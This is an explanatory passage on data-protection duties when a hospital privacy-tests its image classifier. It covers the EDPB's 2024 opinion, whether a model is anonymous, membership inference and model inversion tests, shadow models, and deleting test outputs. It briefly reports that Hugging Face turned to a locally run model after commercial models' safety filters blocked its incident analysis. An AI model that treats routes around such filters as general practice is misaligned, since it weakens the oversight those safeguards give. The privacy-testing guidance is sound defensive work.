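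In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised them on AI models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that the parties should settle their roles and responsibilities before any processing starts. It also applies the principle of data minimisation, under which a controller may use personal data only as far as the purpose requires. The hospital can therefore check its testing tool on CIFAR-10, without using patients' scans, and import scans only to test what public images cannot show. Minimisation still allows a test large enough to be informative. If the hospital needs thousands of non-members to measure a low false positive rate, it should record that reason.

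Testing locally avoids most of these risks, but the hospital has to buy and maintain the hardware. Some methods also depend on outside services, which is easy to overlook. When Ho and colleagues used Gemini to judge reconstructed faces, they sent it four real photographs with each reconstruction. This does little harm when the photographs show public figures from FaceScrub, but a hospital testing on patients' faces would be sending Google identifiable photographs of patients for every face tested.

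The hospital could instead use a model that it runs itself as the judge. After the intrusion, Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. Running the analysis locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. If the hospital replaced Gemini, it would have to compare the new judge with human judgement again, because Ho and colleagues' error rates would not apply to it.

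### Whether the model itself is personal data

Sending the classifier to an outside tester may also count as sharing personal data, even if the scans stay at the hospital. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly from the model or through queries. In assessing that likelihood, authorities should consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

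This likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average leakage rate isn't enough. Aerni and colleagues' most exposed CIFAR-10 image showed how far one record can depart from the average. The hospital would need to test for leakage on the patients most at risk, such as those with unusual scans.

The EDPB lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks a controller could test, but notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it includes. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. Authorities should also consider direct access to the model, so a test that only sends it images and reads its outputs may not be enough. Because the assessment depends on the technology available at the time, a good result from 2024 may not support a claim of anonymity in 2026.

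Measures taken during training also count towards whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB mentions methods that reduce overfitting and, as especially important, privacy techniques such as differential privacy. Jebreel and Sánchez's results support including methods that reduce overfitting, which removed most of the leakage they measured on the CIFAR datasets. But an authority would still have to judge the particular model, and the EDPB does not set a true positive rate below which a model is anonymous.

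### Deleting the results of a test

The output of a test can be as sensitive as the input images. An adversarial copy at a budget of 8/255 looks almost the same as the original, so the person in it is still recognisable to anyone who could recognise them in the original. The EDPB points out that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because they come from statistical inference. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a poor reconstruction of a face, or a mistaken guess that somebody was a patient, is safe to keep.

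A full likelihood-ratio test could leave behind hundreds of shadow models, which are easy to forget and can each leak the hospital's scans. Someone who obtained these models could attack them instead of the protected classifier.

| Output | What it can reveal | What the tester can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial copies | The people or scans in the originals | Robust accuracy, attack settings and random seed |
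| Reconstructed faces | What a person in the training set looks like | Leakage score and details of the judge |
| Lists of likely members | Who may have been a patient | True and false positive rates, with the number of people tested |
| Shadow models | Scans that the models memorised | Number of models and training settings |

Deletion makes it harder to check or improve the analysis later. Smith and colleagues could rescore their reconstructed faces with a second judge only because they had kept them. A tester who has deleted the faces must run the attack again, and must also retrain any deleted shadow models to run a new likelihood-ratio test. Testers can redo this work if they keep the code, settings and random seeds, as long as the hospital still has the original scans.

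The hospital also cannot delete everything, because it may have to justify a claim that its model is anonymous. The EDPB advises authorities to look for reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the protective measures worked, it may conclude that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The reports can normally give totals and error rates without naming patients or showing their scans.

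If the hospital expects someone to review the test, it can keep the sensitive outputs encrypted until a fixed date and then delete them. It should choose the date before the test begins and also delete backups, temporary files and any copies held by a data processor. Until the outputs are deleted, a thief who gets both them and the key could learn more about the patients than the finished classifier would reveal.
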